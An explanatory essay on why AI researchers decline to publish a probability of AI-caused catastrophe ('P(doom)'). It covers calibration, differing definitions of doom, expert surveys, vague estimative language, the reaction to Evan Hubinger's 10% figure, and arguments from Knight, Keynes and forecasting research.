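# Why researchers decline to give probabilities for AI catastrophe, and what it costs

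## What does it mean to give, or decline to give, a probability of AI catastrophe?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. AI researchers had shared such numbers among themselves for years. The numbers reached a far larger public in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), prominent people in the field had been giving similar odds for some time. Other researchers agree that the danger is real but decline to say how large it is, and some critics think the question has no answer. What the researchers who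 decline are refusing to do depends on what such a number is and what "doom" refers to.

### A number for a belief

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that represents how strongly a person expects something, whether or not anyone could compute it from frequencies. For example, a commuter who knows her train line and has seen the frost might think, without calculating anything, that there is a 20% chance her train will be late this morning. If she writes down a number every morning, a friend can check her estimates. If she wrote 20% on fifty mornings, the train should have been late on about ten of them. If it was late on twenty-five, her estimates were too low. Forecasters call a person calibrated when the stated probabilities match the frequencies in this way, at 20% and at every other level. A single morning can't show whether she is calibrated, because a 20%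 forecast is compatible with both a late train and a punctual one.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock built his research on forecasting around checks of this kind. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) describes the method as tying the forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. He calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is the death of all humans. Nobody would be left to score the forecast if the event happened, and we learn very little if it doesn't. Suppose one researcher puts the probability of extinction by 2036 at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and humanity survives. The first had given that outcome 90% and the second 99.9%, so the evidence favours the second by a factor of about 1.1, which should hardly change anyone's mind about whom to trust.

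There is also no run of similar cases to average over. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, contrasts extinction odds with rain forecasts, which are based on physics and long weather records, and with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on a century of aviation data. She concludes that P(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". That description is fair enough, though it also fits the commuter's 20%. But the commuter can build up a record on the thing she predicts, while an extinction forecaster can at best build one on related questions, such as smaller AI disasters, and hope that the skill carries over.

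### What "doom" covers

Researchers have no standard method for estimating P(doom), and no standard definition of the event it refers to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers, lists human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains that analysts want a wider category than extinction because some outcomes would be about as bad even if people survived. Her paper *Concepts of existential catastrophe* examines four approaches to a definition, including one based on extinction and another based on how much value the world loses.

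A little notation helps here. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates two events that conversation about doom tends to merge. Call C a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part, and E a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. C can happen without E, because people may recover. E can happen without C, because people could lose control bit by bit, through changes in their institutions, with no disaster on any particular day. So:

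P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C)

To take invented figures, a researcher might give C a 20% chance and think humanity would have a 75% chance of recovering from it. Her probability of permanent loss through a catastrophe is then 5%. Adding 7% for the gradual route brings her total for permanent loss to 12%. She could give 20%, 5% or 12% as her P(doom) without changing her mind, and her figure for literal extinction would be different again.

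Survey questions have the same problem. The best-known survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which respondents gave a single probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Different random groups answered three versions of the question. One named future AI advances as the cause, another named human inability to control advanced AI, and the third repeated the first with a limit of 100 years. Failure of control is the narrower event and should have received the lower probability, but its median was 10%, against 5% for AI advances in general. A separate question concerned "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with extinction as the example, and respondents had to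 assume that machines able to outdo human workers at every task will one day exist.

Deadlines matter as much as definitions. Hubinger's figure covers ten years. The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), in a sentence that gives no date. A steady risk of 10% per decade adds up to 50% after about 66 years, so the two men might not disagree. Deadlines and definitions can also change in retelling. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later writes "by 2030", which cuts ten years to about four. Her table of well-known people's figures defines p(doom) as extinction and lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25%, but Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

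Probabilities of AI catastrophe also differ in their conditions. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists several meanings in use, including the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities), given that someone does. A person who puts that last chance at 40%, and the chance that anyone ever builds such AI at 50%, has an unconditional figure of 20%. Both the 40% and the 20% are called P(doom). Two people's figures can be safely compared only when the event, deadline and condition all match, and in public lists they rarely do.

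### Asking experts in an orderly way

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for drawing quantitative judgments from specialists where data or models do not settle the question. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, defines it as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments" about an uncertain quantity, often as a subjective probability distribution, in which the expert assigns probabilities across the possible values instead of naming just one. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan says it is for decisions that cannot wait and warns against using it as a cheap substitute for doing the science. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list uses in civil aviation safety, public health and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. The method they describe, the Classical Model, first tests the experts' calibration on questions whose answers the analysts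 already know, then gives more weight to those who do well. ESPAI is a much lighter instrument, an online questionnaire that took people an estimated 16 minutes. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Morgan also points out that on some topics no expert knows enough to have a basis for prediction. Much of the disagreement between the decliners and their critics is about whether extinction by AI is such a topic.

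### Ways of declining

People decline in at least seven ways, and a survey picks up only some of them.

| Form of declining | What the survey's data then hold |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the invitation | A missing person, reason unknown |
| Skipping the question | A blank, if the software allows one |
| Entering a token answer | A number like any other |
| Using words such as "non-zero" or "serious" | Usually nothing, once the analysts have cleaned the file |
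| Giving only a wide range | One end of the range, or nothing |
| Telling a storyline | Nothing, unless there is a comment box |
| Rejecting the question as meaningless | A blank or a missing person |

In the first of these, which survey researchers call unit nonresponse, an invited person does not take the survey at all. In 2023 Grace and colleagues reached 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 responses, or 15%. Most of those who deleted the email probably never knew that the survey asked for odds on extinction, so the other 85% should not be counted as refusing to give them. The invitation described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so that people would not opt in or out because of their opinions, though some will have recognised the survey from earlier rounds.

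A skipped question, or item nonresponse, is better evidence, because the person has at least seen the question. Skipping was rare, with an average of 96% of those who saw a question answering it. But the question about good and bad long-run outcomes, where the answers had to add up to 100%, could not be skipped. Everyone who saw it answered, and the survey team suspects the software was the reason. A researcher who thought that no number was justified could abandon the questionnaire at that point or enter an answer anyway.

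Such a person gives a token answer, a number such as 0%, 5% or 50% that is entered to get past the question and does not report a considered belief. Nobody can tell which individual answers are token ones, since some people really do believe 5%. Experts do notice, though, when a form gives them no way to decline. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* describes an elicitation on two flame retardants, *decaBDE* and *HBCD*. The form let experts choose "very low confidence", which is still a judgment about the evidence, but had no box for "I don't know". The experts considered the distinction very important.

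The politest way to avoid giving a probability is to use words instead, but readers can take the same phrase to mean very different odds. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent gave the classic account of this problem. In March 1951 his office judged that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds that meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour. The official and his staff had read it as far lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the sentence with him, and their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, a later table of such phrases, lists "serious possibility" among those without consensus, because only 49% of analysts came within ten points of the most common reading.

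In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent wanted to keep the bare word "possible" for important matters whose odds nobody can estimate, as an open signal that the writer is giving no odds. He called "serious possibility" and similar phrases an "expression of avoidance" because they suggest odds but let the writer escape responsibility for them. "Non-zero" is closer to Kent's "possible", if the speaker means it as that signal. Neither answer would count in a survey like Grace and colleagues', which removed answers in words from numerical questions unless the meaning was unambiguous.

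Under the same rule, they changed "<20" to 20, so the file now records an upper limit as a best guess. A judgment stated as a range or a set of probabilities, such as "between 1% and 20%", is an imprecise probability. Someone who gives one is only partly declining to give a probability, because the range still excludes values such as 50%. The wider the range, the less it excludes, and "somewhere between 0 and 100" excludes nothing.

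Other people answer by describing the future. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, usually one of a set, with or without a probability. A storyline is a scenario told as a causal sequence of events and deliberately given no probability. Harford argues for descriptions with a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked what sort of machine would supply it, so even an exactly correct forecast might not have helped them. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) combine numbers with scenarios. They split p(doom) into component probabilities and give these illustrative values for several scenarios, but "refrain from any positive predictions" about the true figure, so they still decline to give a probability despite using many percentages.

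Finally, some people reject the question. Shendruk does so outright, arguing that a better method would not help because there is nothing to put into the equations. Government analysts in Kent's day, however, could not by convention write that something was impossible to estimate, and if they tried, their superiors might ask what they were being paid for. Survey respondents can refuse by not answering, but researchers then can't tell whether they objected to the question or were just too busy.

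### No number and a very small number

Declining to give a probability of AI catastrophe is very different from giving a low one. Someone who puts the chance below 0.01%, the figure Growiec and Prettner list for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, claims to know enough to say that one in a thousand is at least ten times too high. Kent gives the example of a race between ten horses, one of which has three legs. Any of them could win, but the odds against the three-legged horse are overwhelming, and everyone can see why. A person who declines to give a probability is saying that they don't have comparable evidence about AI catastrophe.

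People who decline to give a probability may also be badly frightened. Calling the risk "non-zero" rules out only 0%, so the speaker could privately lean towards 1% or 60%. The term can even replace a number that somebody did give. In the week of Hubinger's post, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction within a decade, although Hubinger had said over 10%. Filling a survey's blanks with zeros would be worse, because it would count the people who felt least able to answer as the most confident optimists.

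LeCun has also taken a position between giving a probability and declining to give one. Axios reports him as saying that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The comparison commits him to a view without giving a number, and anyone with an estimate for nuclear war can turn it into an upper bound on the probability of doom.

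## Who declines, and what holds them back?

Most of the well-known people who decline to give a probability of AI catastrophe are worried about AI, and several readily say when they expect machines to match human ability. They differ in how much they hold back, and some have given figures at other times.

### The record, latest first

Tim Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, agreed in 2026 to advise the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute before he had decided how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calls himself "far too uncertain" to argue for a particular position. He still calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He doesn't need a P(doom) for this calculation, because the answer is the same whether the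 risk starts at 1% or at 50%.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gives a number but says it isn't a prediction. In an October 2026 interview with the *Guardian*, he put the chance of extinction at 10–20% over the coming decades. A month earlier, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's figure had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He wanted people to grasp that something extremely serious might happen, and said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. Around the same time, he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026).

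On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added, as Harford quotes, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He also told the programme that it would be silly to say 1%, according to another report on the Chinese site, *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). These remarks don't quite fit together, because if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see why 1% would be silly. Perhaps Hinton rejects precise estimates but thinks he can rule out very low ones. His view would then be an imprecise probability with a lower bound somewhere above 1% and no stated upper bound. Axios reports that he also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

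Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned in September that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", without giving odds. Shendruk lists Altman's P(doom) as ">0%". Altman is much more willing to give dates, and in October 2025 he named March 2028 as OpenAI's target for a fully automated AI researcher.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board and safety committee in the week of the *Newsnight* interview. If people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without better alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and then "most people could die". Axios quotes no figure from him, but in April 2023 Christiano had published a list of probabilities, including 22% for an AI takeover and 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. One short post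 is weak evidence that the new job changed his style, and "I expect" already implies a probability above 50% if superintelligence is built without better alignment.

Official bodies mostly describe the risk in words rather than probabilities. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written by about a hundred experts, covers loss of control at length but gives no probability of its own. Its first edition, in January 2025, noted that some experts find loss of control implausible, some find it likely, and others give it a modest likelihood but worry because it would be so severe. The 2026 edition judged that today's systems aren't capable of causing it. With experts so divided, the report may have no single figure to give, but it could have included the range of estimates.

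Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at about 20% in a 2023 interview with Australia's ABC. In October 2025, he instead argued to the *Wall Street Journal* that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. That argument requires only that the risk be at least 1%, so someone who puts it at 2% can accept the argument as easily as someone who puts it at 60%.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has given the plainest refusal. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he has no P(doom), because a number would imply a precision that isn't there. He called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". In the same conversation he put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at about 50%.

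Hassabis forecasts when human-level AI will arrive but declines to give a probability of catastrophe, even though nobody has observed either. He could reply that AI capabilities follow a trend he can extrapolate, whereas a catastrophe depends on what people and machines do afterwards. His forecast for 2030 will also be easy to check. A less charitable explanation is that an early date makes an AI company look important, while a high chance of disaster makes it look reckless. But that explanation is a guess, whereas Hassabis has stated his reason.

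In May 2023, Hassabis, Altman, Hinton and Bengio all signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no probability, and the four probably could not have agreed on one.

### What happened when Evan Hubinger gave a figure

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post and replies from two colleagues still at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, gave his figure of over 10%, and added that Anthropic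 did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on overseeing AI systems, gave no probability, but said that extinction "could happen in the next few years" and that senior employees tended to be more concerned than junior ones.

City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger also stressed that the risk from current models was low. His worry was superintelligence, which might arise once AI systems help to build their own successors. Headlines mostly left out this qualification, as in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

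Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with posts about earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Politicians reacted to Coxon's post within two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development, and British politician Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

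Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, so many commentators saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or a deliberate attempt to use fear as marketing. Anthropic's spokesperson spoke of "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and defended the company's safeguards, but did not put a number on the risks.

Engineers were among the harshest critics. In *The contagion of fear*, Bryan Cantrill (2026), who builds computers, confesses to a prank from his first year at university. He and some friends told a room full of humanities students that a virus was spreading through the machines. The students pulled out cables and lost their work, and many refused to believe the pranksters when they admitted the truth. Cantrill concludes that experts must be especially careful when they raise an alarm, because the public has to trust them. He tells parents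 that the figure would give a newborn a greater than one-in-ten chance of being killed by AI before middle school, and he asks for evidence as extraordinary as that claim. He also objects that engineering requires action in the physical world, where machines can do only what people have equipped them to do.

The 10% figure was Hubinger's. Cantrill attributes it first to Coxon and then to Hubinger, and the September report on 凤凰网 attributes it to Coxon alone. Coxon had given a warning without a number, but within a few days others had credited him with one.

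Jake Gold, another engineer, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title sounds to most people like an expert estimate, although, as Shendruk also objects, it isn't based on past cases. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can help technical people compare and update their beliefs. He also thinks that AI poses serious risks and that people should say so in public, but without what he calls "a made-up probability".

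Other critics attacked the people who give such estimates. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, writes that "some people are just crazy" and recommends treating AI's leading developers as fringe activists. He lists Dario Amodei's published odds of 10–25% alongside Amodei's other warnings, such as the fear in 2019 that OpenAI's GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, was too dangerous to release. The computer scientist Cal Newport called the rhetoric "deranged". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he quotes Hubinger and Marks together and objects that they claim to be building something that could kill everyone, yet carry on building it. He thinks the danger comes from one narrow class of system, AI agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools, and says that the companies could simply stop making them.

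Hubinger's defenders had some decent arguments. His figure was not unusual among his peers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compares it with the 2022 round of ESPAI, in which the typical answers were 5% for AI in general and 10% for a loss of control, the same as in 2023. Those questions did not have his ten-year limit, so his claim is stronger than the comparison suggests. Axios' reporters, who had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies, found them increasingly frightened. The reporters thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does, but admitted that outsiders cannot check such vague warnings.

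Giving a number seems to explain only part of the abuse. Newport was as angry with Marks, who gave none, and Cantrill was harshest about Coxon, though he believed that Coxon had given one. So a researcher who takes Gold's advice and warns in words should still expect anger. But the percentage did bring extra trouble. The headlines and Cantrill's reference to a newborn drew on it, and it prompted Gold to look at Hubinger's CV, where he found that Hubinger had left college only in 2019. Amodei's case suggests that critics can also keep quoting an old figure for years. An onlooker with a private estimate of 10% would have learned in September that publishing it invites strangers to examine their career. It is harder to establish whether anyone has kept quiet for that reason.

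### Conscience, employers and lawyers

Gowers gives the best first-hand account of a motive other than principle. He writes that part of him had been "actively resisting" thinking about extinction, for fear of the duties that might follow. He wonders whether, if he came to believe that everyone had a 30% chance of dying within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk. He compares this to his refusal, years ago, to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. A person who deliberately avoids forming an estimate has none to reveal, so an anonymous survey, which protects people from embarrassment, would not elicit one.

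There is weaker evidence that fear of seeming alarmist holds researchers back. Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If he is right, public statements understate what insiders believe. But he is one witness, and he was making a case against his former employers. Lichtenberg also says that extinction was long outside "career-safe" political speech, but he is a journalist summarizing the situation, and he names nobody who lost a job for discussing it.

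Hinton is the clearest case of an employer's influence. When he left Google in May 2023, he wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. He also cited his age as a reason for leaving. He first gave his estimate of about 10% for AI catastrophe that same year.

Some AI company employees have also faced legal constraints on what they say. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after her report. A few weeks later thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. But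 a bare estimate of the chance of extinction neither criticises an employer nor reveals what someone saw there, so such agreements can explain only part of the reluctance to give percentages.

When a company prepares to sell shares, its lawyers may also urge executives to avoid figures that could turn up later in a lawsuit, but this is speculation. American law requires a company going public to describe its material risks to investors, but not to give a probability for each. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) calls the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and asks how the lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI will word it. Legal advice could explain Altman's vagueness, but he was vague about the odds long before his company prepared to sell shares. Hubinger and Marks posted while Anthropic was preparing to do so, though Marks was careful to say that he spoke in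 a personal capacity.

### Words to give, numbers to receive

Some of the reluctance may have little to do with AI. In an experiment published in 1990, the psychologists Ido Erev and Brent Cohen asked basketball experts in Israel to judge how likely events were in coming games, both in words, such as "likely", and in numbers. Students then used the judgments to assess how attractive gambles on those events were. Most of the experts preferred to give their judgments in words, while most of the students preferred to receive numbers. Erev and Cohen called this the preference paradox.

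Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and two colleagues followed it up in 1993 with a questionnaire that asked people whether they preferred words or numbers for giving and for receiving information about uncertainty, and why. Again, most people preferred to receive numbers, most preferred to give words, and many held both preferences. Those who favoured words found them easier and more natural, while those who favoured numbers valued precision. People were more willing to use numbers when they had solid information and the matter was important, and more willing to use words when their information was vague.

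Human extinction from AI is as important as any subject could be, which makes a precise probability desirable, but the information about it is extremely vague, which makes one hard to give. Journalists and officials, who have to use the answer, ask for a figure, while researchers, who know how little they have to go on, offer "non-zero". Both sides may be acting in good faith, and a journalist in the researcher's position might well answer in words too.

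The experts in Erev and Cohen's experiments preferred not to give numbers but could when asked, whereas someone like Hassabis says he has no number to give. The preference for words explains why people with an estimate often express it as a phrase, and perhaps why "non-zero" became so popular, but it can't show that everyone who says "non-zero" has an estimate.

### Scientific reticence

Climate scientists have written more than AI researchers about their own caution. The best-known account is James Hansen's 2007 paper *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*. Hansen, then at NASA, had testified in a case that car manufacturers brought against California. One of their lawyers asked him to name a glaciologist who agreed that the sea might rise by more than a metre this century. Hansen couldn't name one immediately, although specialists had told him privately how worried they were about the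 ice sheets.

Hansen attributed the difference to professional habit and incentives. A scientist who raises a false alarm soon suffers for it personally, whereas the harm from saying too little comes later and falls on everyone. He also suspected that scientists who played down the danger got research money more easily, and he recalled losing government funding after an early paper on global warming.

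Hansen was willing to put a figure on the danger. He supposed that melting ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that the amount would double every decade. Adding 1, 2, 4, 8 cm and so on gives a rise of about 5 metres by 2095. He admitted that he couldn't prove the doubling time, but thought it a far better guess than a linear rise. His colleagues were reluctant to publish this kind of estimate, which was alarming and easy to follow but depended on a doubling time that nobody had measured.

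Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues looked for the same habit in past forecasts. Their 2013 paper, *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, reviewed studies comparing projections with what later happened, and found that scientists had underestimated several important changes. They trace this to scientific values such as restraint, scepticism and a distrust of emotion, which make a dramatic result feel suspect even when the evidence supports it. Scientists influenced by these values ask for stronger proof before publishing a frightening figure than before publishing a mild one.

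Hansen's evidence is his own testimony, and he has a grievance. Brysse and her colleagues have better evidence because they could compare forecasts with outcomes, though forecasts can turn out too low for reasons other than temperament, such as a process missing from a model. Nobody can make that comparison for AI extinction. Coxon describes senior researchers who are frightened in private and measured in public, which closely resembles Hansen's account of the glaciologists and is about as strong as evidence. If AI researchers are reticent in the same way, they should withhold high estimates more than low ones. LeCun's very low estimate is undramatic, so this kind of reticence would give him no reason to withhold it.

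### The reward for a bold number

People who warn about AI may also have a financial motive that glaciologists mostly lack, because they may own shares in the technology. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction advertises how powerful the technology is. Harford lists attention and reputation among the common reasons for making any forecast. His example is Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods did not work especially well but who prospered by advertising the predictions that came true. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% runs even less risk than Babson did, because humanity's survival would barely count against that forecast.

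Coxon answered the charge of marketing by telling Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That largely clears Coxon, but it does less for Hubinger, who gave the number and stayed. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger had faced the same suspicion earlier, before a committee of Canadian MPs. In the record on openparliament.ca, he calls the idea of a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false" because the concerns are decades old and predate both companies. He allows that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, and companies can use a concern for marketing even if it is older than they are.

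It is less clear that the number itself attracts the attention. Coxon's post reached its enormous audience without one, and Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference from earlier warnings to timing, because Americans had turned against data centres in the months before. According to Axios, though, the story became far more explosive once Hubinger backed Coxon. Hubinger gave a percentage, held a senior title and used the phrase "kill all humans" followed by an exclamation mark, and there is no way to tell which of these drew the attention.

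People who give a probability reliably get a place in the lists that newspapers and websites compile. Axios lists Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, at 99.99%. Shendruk's table, headed "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)", doesn't include Hassabis, who runs one of the world's leading AI laboratories.

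## Is there a good argument that no number should be given?

Hassabis declined to give a P(doom) because a number would imply precision that nobody has. Unlike fear of an employer or of embarrassment, that reason would apply to every researcher. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They ask how readers would react if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Readers would want to see evidence before accepting the figure.

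The strongest case for refusing combines their essay with a worry of Gold's:

1. Strangers should rely on a probability only if it has support they can check, such as similar past cases, a tested theory or the forecaster's track record.
2. Nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has ever happened.
3. Nobody has a tested theory from which to calculate its probability.
4. Nobody has a track record of forecasting it, and skill at other forecasts may not carry over.
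5. The public still hears a percentage from an expert as though it had such support.
6. Nobody should publish a number that the public will trust far more than it deserves.

Therefore, nobody should publish a probability of AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor defend the first four premises but conclude only that governments shouldn't base policy on these numbers. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise or to companies using forecasts, and they say they aren't asking forecasters to stop publishing. An argument that no number should be given also needs the last two premises, which are about how people interpret numbers.

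### Past cases, theories and track records

To estimate the probability of an event, analysts can look at how often it happened in a group of past cases, called a reference class. A car insurer might use drivers in the same city, or drivers of the same age in that city, and the choice might move the estimate by 20%. Choosing a class is harder for political events. Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro in 2015 would have been unprecedented, but that forecasters could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the choice always involves some intuition, but they think it is much harder still for AI extinction. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build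 superintelligence or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases, as it does with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing power human-level AI would need, based on the assumption that it needs about as much as a brain. Even if that assumption were right, the estimates would not show whether people could control such an AI.

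The European Union's code of practice tells developers of the most advanced models to use the best current methods for modeling risk, but there is no consensus on what those are, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts. Its example of success is a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which broke a meltdown down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. This worked because engineers could list most of the ways a reactor fails, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI system. Jackson and colleagues don't conclude that people should stop trying. They describe one method that gives bands of risk instead of single figures and documents every assumption, so that others can dispute it.

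The remaining basis for trusting a forecast is the forecaster's record, but Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could use it to detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. This affects only about one event in a hundred and changes the expected score on those events by only about 0.01, so F's average advantage is roughly 0.0001. Luck moves each individual score by about 0.3. Averaging over N events divides the effect of luck by √N, so F would need at least ten million forecasts for the advantage to emerge. Narayanan and Kapoor put the number needed for 95% confidence at around a hundred million under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

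This goes too far, because the huge numbers come from scoring all the forecasts together. Suppose a checker looks only at events that G gave a 1% chance, and their true average probability is 0.5%. Out of 2,000 such events, about ten should happen, instead of the twenty that G's figure implies. If G were right, a shortfall that large would happen by luck only about once in a hundred times. Two thousand forecasts of rare events is a lot to ask of one person, but far fewer than a hundred million. A more serious problem is that skill at forecasting floods or coups still may not carry over to AI.

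### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight made almost the same three-way division in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). People can calculate some probabilities from the set-up, as with dice, and find others by counting cases, as fire insurers do. They can do neither for a third group, which Knight called estimates, because each situation is too unusual. He called measurable cases "risk" and the rest "uncertainty", which economists still call Knightian uncertainty. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to expand a factory has no similar cases to count. Knight noticed, though, that the manufacturer still makes the best estimate he can, and often has a view on how far to trust it.

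John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that some probabilities have no numerical value. In his 1937 article *The General Theory of Employment*, he called our knowledge of the future "fluctuating, vague and uncertain". His examples of things "we simply do not know", reproduced in SUERF's *radical uncertainty*, included the price of copper in twenty years' time, the obsolescence of a new invention and the prospect of a European war, which began two and a half years later.

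Keynes's view leaves room for judgments about likelihood. According to Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, he treated uncertainty as a matter of degree and thought people could have grounds for belief even when they couldn't calculate a probability. A European could sensibly have thought war more likely in 1937 than in 1927 without a figure for either year. In the *Treatise*, Keynes also noted that insurance underwriters would quote a price for almost any danger. He denied that their prices revealed exact probabilities, since an underwriter only has to be confident that the premium is higher than the risk. So someone with no definite probability may still be able to give an upper bound.

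### The case for giving a number anyway

Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Like Kent, he thinks vague phrases hide important differences. A space agency may plan differently for a 5% chance of a Mars landing by 2050 than for a 25% chance, but "unlikely" covers both. Alexander responds to the charge of false precision by saying that when very good forecasters give events a 23% chance, those events happen closer to 23% of the time than 20%.

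He also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much its author knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and 50% is also the best answer for a coin with an unknown bias. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind the figure can ask. This answers Hassabis's objection, because on this view 10% is a person's judgment after weighing the arguments and doesn't imply precision. It doesn't answer Gold's, because most headlines left out Hubinger's own qualification and would probably leave out a note about weak evidence too.

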